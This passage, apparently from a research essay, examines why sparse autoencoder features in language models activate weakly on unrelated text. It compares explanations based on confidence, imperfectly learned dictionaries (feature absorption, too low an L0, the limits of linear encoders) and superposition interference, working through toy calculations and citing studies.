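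The example is invented and shows only that correct features can look this way. It doesn't explain the Arabic feature, because a character is either Arabic or not. It also matters less in larger models, because their later layers can turn a feature's strength into a more complicated effect, so they have less need to spread one quantity over two features.

However, the same equation suggests why a one-layer model might use activation strength to represent confidence. Suppose the feature raises the log-odds of Arabic tokens by 1 for every unit of activation. An activation of 5 multiplies their odds by about 148, but an activation of 0.5 multiplies them by only about 1.6. Weak activations are thus a natural way to make small adjustments to a prediction. But training does little to remove mistakes that barely change the output, so one would expect to find weak errors whether or not weak activations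 represent low confidence.

### Different concepts at different strengths

A stronger hypothesis is that a single unit stands for one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the neurons of several language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They fed the models labelled text, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or science and technology, and recorded each neuron's activations separately for each label. For the neurons that responded most to a topic, the activations for each label formed a bell-shaped curve with its own centre, and the curves overlapped only partly.

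They then read examples from different parts of these curves. For one Llama neuron associated with science and technology, stories near the middle of the curve were about microprocessors. Near the upper end they mixed technology with business, as in a story about subscription plans for wireless internet. Near the lower end were stories with a flavour of sport or world affairs, including one about a gene that made for marathon runners. (The subjects were mice, one suspects, though the shortened text calls them racers.)

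Haider and colleagues assign each concept the range of activations within 2.5 standard deviations of its average. Setting a group of neurons to zero only within that range reduced accuracy on other topics less than switching the neurons off entirely. With Llama on news topics, accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 percentage points instead of 66. The ranges therefore separate the concepts to some degree, but a fall of 48 points means they still overlap a great deal. In neurons that responded less to a topic, the activation curves overlapped almost completely.

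Neurons are also not SAE features. They are active on nearly every token and can be negative, so a low value of a neuron is a different thing from a weak activation of a sparse feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore repeated the analysis on SAEs. They scored each unit by how far apart its activation curves are for $k$ different concepts:

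$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on text with concept $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. $D$ ranges from 0, when all the distributions are identical, to 1, when none of them overlap. On the four news topics, the average $D$ was 0.37 for the neurons of the model Gemma-2-2B, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

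These averages are weaker evidence for separate ranges than they seem. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the full score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, even though such a unit has no second concept that could occupy another range. An SAE could therefore score well because many of its features fire on only one topic. The individual features they plotted are more informative. Some had clearly separate curves for different topics, while others had curves that overlapped completely. These SAEs also had thresholds that remove the weakest activations, so we can learn little from these results about features that are barely active.

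In an earlier preprint with the same title, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs with fewer active features per token usually separated concepts better, but not always. On a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the score fell by 18% when L0 went from 116 to 55. If the activations that a sparser SAE gives up were only noise, the score should have kept rising. This result is only suggestive, because the sparser SAE was trained separately, and its features may differ in other ways.

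*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons (2025)*, however, reports that the groups of tokens a neuron responds to overlap across activation ranges rather than occupying separate ones, and that the tokens become more alike as activation rises. If several concepts share the same low range, the strength of a weak activation does not help identify which of them is present.

Even interpreting each range of activations separately would not always support the view that a neuron's activation strength measures closeness to a single central idea. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations (2023)* describes neurons in image-recognition networks at every level of activation instead of only the highest. Of 128 randomly chosen neurons, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations.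 Only about 15% responded to related concepts throughout, as that view requires.

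## The view that the dictionary is imperfectly learned

A feature may also activate weakly on the wrong text because the SAE has learned it slightly wrong. On this view, the model has a clean direction for the concept, and the SAE has found one close to it. Bricken and colleagues suggested this when they saw that low activation intervals fitted Jermyn's hypotheses less well than high ones. They wrote that a feature at a slight angle to the one they would have liked to learn could behave inconsistently in its lower intervals.

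### A feature at a slight angle

Suppose the right concept has the direction $u$ and an unrelated concept has the direction $v$, at right angles to $u$. Both vectors have length one. The SAE's encoder weights for the right concept also have length one, but they lean 10 degrees towards $v$:

$$w = \cos(10^\circ)\,u + \sin(10^\circ)\,v \approx 0.985\,u + 0.174\,v .$$

With no bias, text that contains the right concept at strength 5 produces an activation of 4.92, which is less than 2% too low. Text that contains only the unrelated concept at strength 5 produces an activation of 0.87. If neither concept ever exceeds strength 5, every activation above 0.87 is on text with the right concept, and only weak activations can occur on text without it.

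The more common the unrelated concept is, the less specific the feature is at weak activations. Suppose the right concept occurs on 1,000 tokens and the unrelated one on 5,000 others, with the strengths of both spread evenly from 0 to 5. All 5,000 of the wrong activations fall below 0.87, along with about 176 of the right ones, so specificity is about 3% below 0.87 and 100% above it. A bias of −1 would stop the feature from activating on the unrelated concept, but also on the right concept wherever its strength is below about 1.

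With a larger angle, errors occur at stronger activations. Jermyn scored many features as consistent at every strength, but some were consistent only in the top 60% of their range and quickly became less interpretable below that. The angle would have to be about 22 degrees, which is no longer very slight, for a single unrelated concept as strong as the right one to cause errors throughout the bottom 40%.

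The encoder weights may also tilt towards many concepts at once. If the same 10-degree tilt is split equally among a hundred unrelated concepts, each concept at strength 5 produces an activation of only 0.087. The feature would then be weakly active on a hundred different subjects, and an annotator looking at its weakest activations would find no pattern in them.

The angle between a feature's encoder weights and its direction is probably a poor measure of this error. Neel Nanda argues in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that the two should differ, because the encoder weights also have to avoid picking up similar concepts. The median angle in his replication was 60 degrees.

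For example, suppose two concepts have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Encoder weights equal to the first direction would give 3 when only the second concept is present, at strength 5. Weights at right angles to the second direction would give 0, and they can still measure the first concept correctly, although they point 37 degrees away from its direction. The relevant angle is therefore the one between the encoder weights and the best detecting weights, which nobody knows for a real model.

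The one obvious fault in Nanda's SAE was that about 60% of its 16,384 features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of these rare features fired together. Nanda could not work out what they had in common, and they contributed very little to the reconstruction. In Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, only about 11% of features were dead or very rare, so the size of this problem depends on how the SAE is trained.

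### What one linear layer cannot separate

It is easy to point the encoder weights away from one similar concept, but it can be impossible to point them away from all similar concepts at once, in which case more training does not help.

Suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each feature's encoder weights equal its concept's direction. When one concept is present alone at strength 1, its feature gets 1 and the other two get −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so all three activations are correct. But when the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, each of their features gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value.

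To avoid this, the first feature's weights would have to be at right angles to both of the other directions, but only the zero vector in the plane is. If the weights are at right angles to the second direction only, the first feature has the correct activation when the second concept is also present, but it does not activate when the third concept is as strong as the first.

A sparse-coding search avoids this problem. It looks for the smallest set of non-negative activations that rebuilds the vector, and here it finds the first two concepts, each at strength 1. This works because the search considers the features together, so once it has attributed part of the vector to one feature, it doesn't count that part as evidence for another. The encoder, by contrast, computes each feature separately in one step.

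O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a model stores $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, with $M < N$, and up to $K \geq 2$ of them can be present at once. No linear layer followed by a ReLU can recover the right activations for every combination. This holds even when $M$ is at least $K \log(N/K)$, which, according to compressed sensing theory, is enough for a search to recover the activations.

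The proof follows the same steps as the example in the plane. If the encoder is right about each concept alone and about every pair, no concept contributes to another's pre-activation. The encoder would then be making $N$ independent measurements of a vector with $M$ dimensions, which is impossible because $N > M$. O'Neill and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the amortisation gap, because an SAE spreads the work of inference over all inputs by learning one fast rule instead of solving a new problem for each one.

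In the plane, the errors make present concepts look weak. In a real SAE, with thousands of features, the compromise can also make absent concepts look present. If five active concepts each contribute 0.2 to the pre-activation of a sixth feature with no bias, that feature has an activation of 1 although its concept is absent. A search could reconstruct the vector from the other five features and leave the sixth at zero.

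The theorem does not show how common such errors are, because it requires the encoder to be right about every possible combination of concepts. O'Neill and colleagues point out that, according to earlier proofs, an encoder can recover most combinations if it starts close enough to the right dictionary and the concepts occur together at random in a suitable way.

They therefore also ran experiments on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They gave each method the correct dictionary and measured how well its activations correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and searching for the activations separately for each input scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10%. With 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, the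 advantage of the extra hidden layer was slightly larger.

The results on a language model are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on the activations of GPT-2 Small: an SAE, a version with a hidden layer in its encoder, and one that used a sparse-coding search. They had GPT-4o explain 500 features from each and use the explanations to predict which new examples would activate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.83 for the version with the hidden layer, but only about 0.6 for the SAE and the version that used the search.

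If the simple encoder were the main problem, the search should have done better than that. O'Neill and colleagues think they probably trained it poorly, and its reconstruction error was the highest of the three. GPT-4o also wrote its explanations from only the ten tokens that activated each feature most strongly, so we can learn little from the scores about weak activations. O'Neill and colleagues recommend repeating the test with examples from the whole range of activations.

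The search also produced many weak activations. None of its values were exactly zero, though most were tiny, so the researchers had to ignore values below 0.00001 to get a meaningful L0. A better way of inferring activations might make the weak ones more accurate, but it would not necessarily make them rarer.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the simpler encoder because they worried that the classic search methods, several of which they tried, might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the model could not access. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, and the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, resembles the layers that a language model uses to process its own activations. If the model detects concepts about as crudely as the SAE does, some of the SAE's errors may also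 be the model's errors, which is close to the view that the model's own features interfere.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations in a deep model result from many rounds of computation, so requiring a single linear layer to decode them is too restrictive. This question is unsettled, and for the largest dictionaries it is also a practical one. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which search methods could handle tens of millions of features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough, so a more complex encoder isn't guaranteed to close it.

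### Feature absorption

Even where the encoder could separate two concepts, training may favour a dictionary that does not. This can happen when one concept implies another, as every text about beagles is also about dogs. Suppose the model represents "dog" by a direction $p$ and "beagle" by a direction $c$ at right angles to it, each with strength 1. A text about a poodle then has the vector $p$, and a text about a beagle has the vector $p + c$. (The poodle's own direction is left out to keep the sums short.)

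The natural dictionary has one feature for $p$ and one for $c$. Both are active on the beagle text, so L0 is 2. The sum of the activations, which the L1 penalty is proportional to, is also 2.

If the second feature's direction is turned halfway towards "dog", to $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature can reconstruct the beagle text alone, with an activation of about 1.41, and the dog feature can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, but L0 is now 1 and the L1 penalty is lower by almost a third. Nothing changes for the poodle text. The encoder can easily produce this pattern, since the weights $p - c$ give the dog feature an activation of 1 on poodles and 0 on beagles.

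In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead, and the specific feature also represents part of the general concept. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes absorption as a way for SAEs to improve their sparsity score by mixing hierarchical features together.

The Arabic feature does not activate on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature activates instead. This may be an example of an imperfectly learned dictionary, but it could also happen because the model has two separate directions for Arabic.

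A person who looks only at the texts that activate the dog feature will not notice absorption, because they are all about dogs. The feature has lost sensitivity but kept its specificity. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature for deception might fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own feature.

When strengths vary, absorption can make weak activations more or less specific. If "dog" has strength 5 and "beagle" has strength 4.5, the weights $p - c$ give the dog feature an activation of 0.5. The feature is then weakly active on a text that is plainly about a dog, which makes its weak activations more specific. Absorption makes them less specific if it instead removes correct activations that would have been weak. For example, a group of 100 correct and 100 incorrect weak activations has a specificity of 50%, which falls to 29% if absorption removes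 60 of the correct ones.

The specific feature can also become less specific. If the beagle feature's encoder weights give "dog" as much weight as its direction does, a poodle text with "dog" at strength 5 gives a weighted sum of about 3.5. With a bias of −3, the activation is 0.5, compared with about 4.1 on a beagle text with both concepts at strength 5. An annotator could easily conclude that the feature measures closeness to a beagle, although in this example the pattern exists only because combining two concepts lowered the penalty.

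Training can avoid this by tilting the encoder weights away from "dog", as in the example where the two features were perfectly separated. Absorption therefore explains missing activations better than wrong ones.

### Too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE mixes correlated concepts if its L0 is too low, even when neither concept implies the other. Most of their SAEs keep only the strongest activations in each batch of training data and set the rest to zero, which lets the researchers choose L0 directly, without an L1 penalty.

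Their smallest experiment uses artificial data with five concepts in 20 dimensions. Each concept is present 40% of the time, so on average two are present at once. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five concepts correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, it did not, even though the researchers started it from the correct dictionary. The features for the other four concepts each mixed in some of the first.

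If that concept tended to be absent when the others were present, their features contained a negative component of it instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this negative mixing to be especially harmful in language, where most subjects seldom occur together. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a nonsensical negative component of Harry Potter.

The directions in this data are exactly at right angles and the concepts do not interfere with one another, so the mixing comes entirely from how the SAE learns.

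A small calculation shows why training prefers the wrong dictionary. Suppose concepts $A$ and $B$ have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and that half of all texts with $B$ also contain $A$. The SAE may use only one feature for each of these texts. If that feature represents $B$ alone, it rebuilds half of them perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. If its direction leans towards $A$ by an angle $\theta$, and its activation is the best possible one for each text, the average is

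$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The error is smallest at about 32 degrees, where it is 0.19. The leaning feature detects $B$ less well but is a much better use of a single slot. If its encoder weights point in the same direction, it activates at about 1.38 when both concepts are present, 0.85 for $B$ alone and 0.53 for $A$ alone. Its weakest activations would then be on text without $B$, unless a threshold or a stronger feature for $A$ keeps it at zero there.

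Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same thing on a larger scale, with 50 concepts, 11 of which were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the concepts exactly. One with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. One with an L0 of 5 got none of its features entirely right. They then built an SAE from the true concepts and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features.

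Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting their reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would have scored worse on that comparison. This matters for the whole view because there is no agreed measure of whether a dictionary is correct. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied partly on whether features seemed interpretable when they read the examples.

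Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different measure. If a feature represents one concept and most texts do not contain it, most activation vectors should have small projections onto the feature's direction. If a feature mixes many concepts, many more texts will have noticeable projections onto it. They compute these projections for all features over a batch, rank them, and take the value at a fixed position far enough down that it should belong to features whose concepts are absent. On the artificial data with 50 concepts, this value was lowest when L0 was 11, the correct number.

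They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell much below about 200. The features also worked best at an L0 of around 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few features. Since many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, they conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

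The best L0 was less clear in the language models than in the artificial data. For one layer of Gemma, the measure was lowest somewhere in a long, almost flat range above 200. For another layer, most projections were even closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others. SAEs with a trained threshold for each feature deteriorated less at high L0, perhaps because each feature could have its own level.

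None of these experiments measured specificity at different activation strengths. Projections near zero should mean fewer weak activations on unrelated text, but the projections use the features' directions, while the activations also depend on the encoder weights and thresholds. It is plausible that a low L0 makes weak activations unspecific, but this still needs a direct test.

The drop that Fereidouni and colleagues saw on film reviews at the lower L0 fits this account, if an L0 of 55 was too low.

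### Larger and newer dictionaries

If weak activations are unspecific because the dictionary is imperfect, a better dictionary for the same model should make them more specific. Bricken and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that training on more data made features subjectively "sharper" and more interpretable. The difference between their two Arabic features at weak activations is more ambiguous evidence, because the two SAEs, which had the same size and L1 penalty, were trained on different models.

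One objection to this view is that the decline has persisted even though dictionaries have improved a great deal. Templeton and colleagues found it in Claude 3 Sonnet with SAEs of up to 34 million features, more than 8,000 times as many as in the one-layer model's main SAE, and Quirke and colleagues still described it in 2025.

But larger dictionaries still have some of these faults. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used the same kind of linear encoder as the one-layer model's SAE, and an L1 penalty that favors absorption. They also had to describe a much more capable model, presumably with far more concepts, and they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Concepts that an SAE has no feature for are still present in the activation vectors, and parts of them can appear as weak activations of the features it does have.

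A newer SAE does not necessarily have a suitable L0 either. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about the public SAEs, researchers have been choosing L0 partly by a standard that favours mixed features. Features could then remain harder to interpret at weak activations despite years of progress on reconstruction, and this would not be strong evidence against the view that the dictionary is imperfectly learned.

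If every remaining error is taken as a sign of some remaining imperfection, no result could count against this view. To make it testable, its proponents must specify which imperfection causes the errors. If the cause is a low L0, weak activations should become more specific as L0 approaches the right value, even if the dictionary stays the same size. If the cause is absorption, the missing examples of a general concept should be the ones on which a more specific feature fires. If the cause is the linear encoder, more features and more data may not help, but a better encoder should help even with the same dictionary.

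## The view that the model's own features interfere

Even if an SAE had a perfect dictionary, with one feature pointing exactly along the model's direction for each concept, its features could still activate weakly on the wrong text. This can happen because, under superposition, one active concept makes others look slightly active, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains. On this view, many weak activations are errors in the model itself, and improving the dictionary would not remove them.

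### The size of the interference

Call the dot product of the activation vector with a concept's direction the reading for that concept. If a feature's encoder weights equal the direction, its pre-activation is the reading plus the bias. When each concept $j$ has strength $a_j$ and a direction $u_j$ of length one, the reading for concept $i$ is

$$r_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(u_i \cdot u_j).$$

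The first term is the concept's own strength. The sum is the interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-talk.

Suppose the directions are random in a space of $d$ dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so on average each is $1/d$. Since $u_i$ can serve as one of the axes, the square of $u_i \cdot u_j$ also averages $1/d$. The dot products are positive as often as negative, so the contributions of the other concepts average zero and their variances add up:

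$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq i} a_j^2 .$$

The language model Llama 3 8B has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). At that width, a typical dot product is about 1/64, so a concept with strength 5 shifts the readings of other concepts by about 0.08. A hundred such concepts shift them by only about ten times as much, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 25 / 4096} \approx 0.78$, because many contributions cancel.

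Interference is therefore weak only because the contributions differ in sign and partly cancel. If a hundred shifts of 0.08 all had the same sign, they would add up to about 8, more than the strength of a real concept. Ordinary text rarely produces such a combination, but an attacker could look for one.

About half of the shifts are negative, and the ReLU sets any reading below zero to zero. Positive shifts are more of a problem. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that spurious activations become more likely as the dot product between two directions becomes more positive.

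### From readings to specificity

To turn this into a specificity curve, suppose that a concept is present on 0.1% of tokens, always at strength 5. A hundred other concepts are active at strength 5 on every token, in random directions, and their interference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78. Readings then cluster around 5 when the concept is present and around 0 when it is absent, with the same spread in both cases. For a concept with frequency $p$ and strength $s$, Bayes' rule gives

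$$P(\text{present} \mid r) = \left[\,1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{s\,(r - s/2)}{\sigma^2}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

A reading of 2.5 is equally likely with and without the concept, so the probability that the concept is present stays at 0.1%. Higher readings multiply the odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the reading. The table also shows the results for a more common concept and a rarer one.

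| Reading | Factor by which the odds grow | Chance of presence, concept on 10% of tokens | On 0.1% | On 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 60 | 87% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 3.5 | 3,600 | 99.8% | 78% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 217,000 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 68% |

A reading of 3 is equally strong evidence for the concept in every column. It is usually correct for the common concept but usually false for the other two, because tokens without those concepts so greatly outnumber tokens with them that interference produces most of the readings of 3. Most concepts people look for with SAEs are rare, so most of their weak readings are false even when such a reading is fairly good evidence.

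Suppose the feature has a bias of −2.5 and processes a million tokens, 1,000 of which have the concept. It activates on nearly all of those 1,000 and on about 690 others. Only about 5 of the roughly 630 activations below 0.5 are on tokens with the concept, compared with practically all of the 900 above 1.5. Specificity thus declines at weak activations, as is commonly observed, even though the feature's direction is exactly right.

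The calculated curve is probably too steep. The evidence from the Arabic feature grows about 150-fold between its weakest activations and those above 5. In the calculation, the same growth takes only 0.6 units, about an eighth of the concept's strength. The curve stays steep even if the concept's strength varies evenly between 0 and 5, with the chance that the concept is present rising from 1% at a reading of 2 to 90% at 3.5. In a real model, the number of active concepts and their strengths also differ from token to token, which would make the curve more gradual. The other explanations may also contribute.

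The amount of interference depends heavily on the layer's width. In a layer with 512 dimensions, like the one that Bricken and colleagues studied, the same hundred concepts would produce a standard deviation of 2.2. Even at a reading of 5, there would be only a 1.3% chance that the concept is present. A model that narrow could detect such a rare concept from its reading only if far fewer concepts were active at once.

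### How toy models filter interference

Interference hurts a model's performance, but only slightly if its concepts are sparse. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between concepts with overlapping directions. In simultaneous interference, both concepts are present and distort each other's readings. In alternating interference, only one is present and can be mistaken for the other. If each concept independently occurs on 0.1% of tokens, exactly one is present on about 0.2% of tokens, but both are present on only one in a million. Toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data with known concepts, tend not to develop overlaps that cause a lot of simultaneous interference, but they do develop overlaps that cause the alternating kind. Weak activations on the wrong text are alternating interference, so training does not prevent the overlaps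 that cause them.

The model can instead filter out weak readings. The simplest filter is a negative bias followed by a ReLU, but, as Shi and colleagues point out, the bias also lowers the activations of concepts that are present. A bias of −3 removes almost all the interference in the example above, but it also reduces a true strength of 5 to 2.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) examined how a trained network deals with this problem. Their data had 512 concepts. Each was present in one in 64 samples, at a strength between 0 and 1, so a sample contained about eight concepts. They compressed the data into 64 dimensions with a fixed random projection, then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the original strengths. In the networks they examined most closely, most concepts had one or two neurons of their own.

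The researchers tested these neurons by giving the network samples that each contained a single concept, at different strengths. Even with no interference from other concepts, the neurons output zero until the strength reached about 0.4. During training, weaker readings had usually come from other concepts, so zero was a better guess than the reading.

A concept with a single neuron has only one threshold, after which the output must rise in a straight line. Pairs of neurons did better. They output zero for readings below about 0.4, which were "likely interference", and nearly the concept's true strength for readings above about 0.8, which were "likely real". Between those values, the output rose quickly. Even for strong readings, it stayed slightly below the true strength because there was always some chance that the concept was absent.

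When every concept was four times rarer, fewer were present at once, so they interfered less, and the two cut-offs fell to about 0.3 and 0.6. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 for the first network and 0.10 for the second, so the noise halved while the lower cut-off fell by only a quarter. The cut-off probably fell less than the noise because each concept was also less likely to be present, so detecting it required stronger evidence relative to the noise.

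The network did not discard weak readings completely, because it also had about 65 neurons that responded to most concepts. Together, these neurons added a small amount to every output, roughly in proportion to the concept's strength. Jermyn and colleagues think this allows for the small chance that a weak reading is real. In this network, then, a weak output does indicate low confidence, as in the confidence view. But the confidence is low because the network's directions are crowded, not because the input is ambiguous.

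The same reasoning applies to the specificity curve. The guess at a concept's strength that minimises the squared error is the probability that the concept is present times 5, its strength when present. This gives about 0.3 at a reading of 3, 3.9 at 3.5 and nearly 5 at 4. A language model that guessed this way would suppress most false readings before they affected later layers. The toy network learned to do something similar because its only task was to recover the concepts. A language model is trained to predict text, so it would need such filtering only where false readings make its predictions worse.

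### What a perfect dictionary would still show

The suggestion by Templeton and colleagues that the model itself misfires can mean two things, which have different consequences for SAEs.

Even when the activation vector contains only concepts that are present, their directions may overlap with that of an absent concept. Any linear readout along the absent concept's direction then gives a small false value, whether the readout belongs to an SAE or to the model's next layer. This error is part of the amortisation gap, because a sparse-coding search could avoid it. Shi and colleagues report that for $K$ active concepts, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with $K^2$, while a search needs a number roughly proportional to $K$. For 100 active concepts out of a million, ignoring constant factors, the estimates are 10,000 dimensions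 for the linear readout and about 920 for the search. A model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two.

Alternatively, interference may already have activated a neuron in an earlier layer. Suppose the neuron detects a concept with a cut-off of 3, and interference alone produces a reading of 3.5. The neuron then adds the concept's direction to the activation vector with strength 0.5. An SAE at a later layer with the right dictionary and a perfect search would give the feature an activation of 0.5, which accurately describes the vector even though the concept is absent from the text.

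Only errors of the latter kind would remain no matter how much the SAE improved. The overlap errors would remain even with a perfect dictionary if the encoder were linear, but a better encoder could in principle remove them.

In practice, a better encoder may fit the interference instead. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. One SAE they tested selects features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before selecting the next. It reconstructed the data well but did not learn the true concepts, because it used its features to fit the noise from overlapping directions. All the SAEs compared had only 4,096 features, so the results do not show how such an encoder would behave with a feature for every concept.

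SAEs trained on real models also provide some evidence. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that features active on a general prompt sometimes switch off when the prompt becomes more specific. To test whether interference could be the reason, the researchers moved activation vectors along the directions of other features and checked which features the SAE no longer detected. Some features disappeared, but too few to explain the losses on real prompts. The experiment concerns missing activations rather than false ones, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many weak activations interference causes.

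### Interference in the weights

Interference should also be visible in a model's weights. The weight between two features in successive layers is how much the first feature's activation adds to the second's pre-activation. The first feature affects the second through an activation vector with a limited number of dimensions, so the weight depends on the dot product between the direction that the first adds and the direction that the second reads. This dot product is rarely exactly zero, even when the features are unrelated. Weights that serve no purpose are called interference weights.

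Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the effect in a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They removed weights one at a time to see which ones improved the network's performance. When they trained a second network from a different starting point, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a threshold on size could not separate them. The researchers call the note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

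Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 256-entry activation vectors and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

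This is good evidence for the distinctive part of the view, because the weight connects two tokens and was found without learning a dictionary, so a badly learned dictionary cannot be the cause. But it is a weight rather than a false feature activation. Turner and colleagues also found the same mixture of helpful, harmful and ineffective weights among those leading into features, which they obtained with a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input). A harmful weight of that sort could raise a feature's pre-activation on the wrong text.

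Harmful weights occur at every size, but their effects are limited. When the researchers removed the 70% of weights that least affected the model's output probabilities, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, presumably because training mainly corrects errors that change the output noticeably. If the same is true of activations, the false ones that remain after training should be mostly weak.

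The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A larger model has more room for its directions but presumably also represents many more concepts, so it could have either more or less interference.

### Real directions are not random

The main objection to the calculation is that a model's directions come from training, which one might expect to space them better than chance would.

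On average there is little room for improvement. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for $N$ directions of length one in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (u_i \cdot u_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{N(N-d)}{d}.$$

Dividing by the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs gives a smallest possible average squared dot product of $(N-d)/\big(d(N-1)\big)$, compared with $1/d$ for random directions. With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the best arrangement lowers the average by only 0.4%. With 16,384 concepts, it lowers the average by 25%, which reduces the standard deviation of the interference by 13%.

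But this bound applies to all pairs of concepts, and interference depends on which concepts occur together. A model could keep concepts that occur together well apart and let others overlap more. It could also give some concepts less overlap overall. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in trained toy models, the most important features overlap about as much as random directions do, while less important ones overlap more. If rare concepts are mostly among the less important ones, the formula underestimates their interference.

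Overlap between related concepts can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Words that tend to occur together often ended up with similar directions. For example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which helped the network reconstruct lists containing both. They call this constructive interference. It was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

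The random model's variance formula does not apply when the contributions of related concepts add up instead of cancelling. For example, if ten related concepts at strength 5 each have a dot product of 0.1 with another concept, they shift its reading by 5, as much as if that concept were present at strength 5.

However, constructive interference does not prevent false activations. A passage about December that does not mention Christmas still gets a higher reading for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues' networks still needed a ReLU and a negative bias to suppress the remaining harmful interference. As with the beagle feature, an annotator could mistake a weak activation on the December passage for a measure of how close the passage is to the concept.

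Concepts unrelated to Christmas can still interfere with it as in the random model. The formula therefore describes weak activations better on unrelated text than on related text.

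## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The five explanations can all be true at once. The same feature might activate weakly on one passage because the model is unsure of the subject, and on another because several unrelated directions overlap with the feature's direction. The explanations also predict almost the same histogram of activations, with many weak ones, mostly on text without the concept, and a few strong ones, mostly on text with it. For example, both encoder weights that point 10 degrees away from the right direction and interference from a hundred unrelated concepts produce this pattern.

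Telling the explanations apart therefore requires evidence besides the histogram. They predict different results from removing the weak activations, making the text more or less ambiguous, training a different SAE, or using artificial data with known concepts.

### Removing the weak activations

If weak activations are only noise that the SAE has fitted, setting them to zero should worsen the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's predictions. If the model uses what they represent, its predictions should get worse too.

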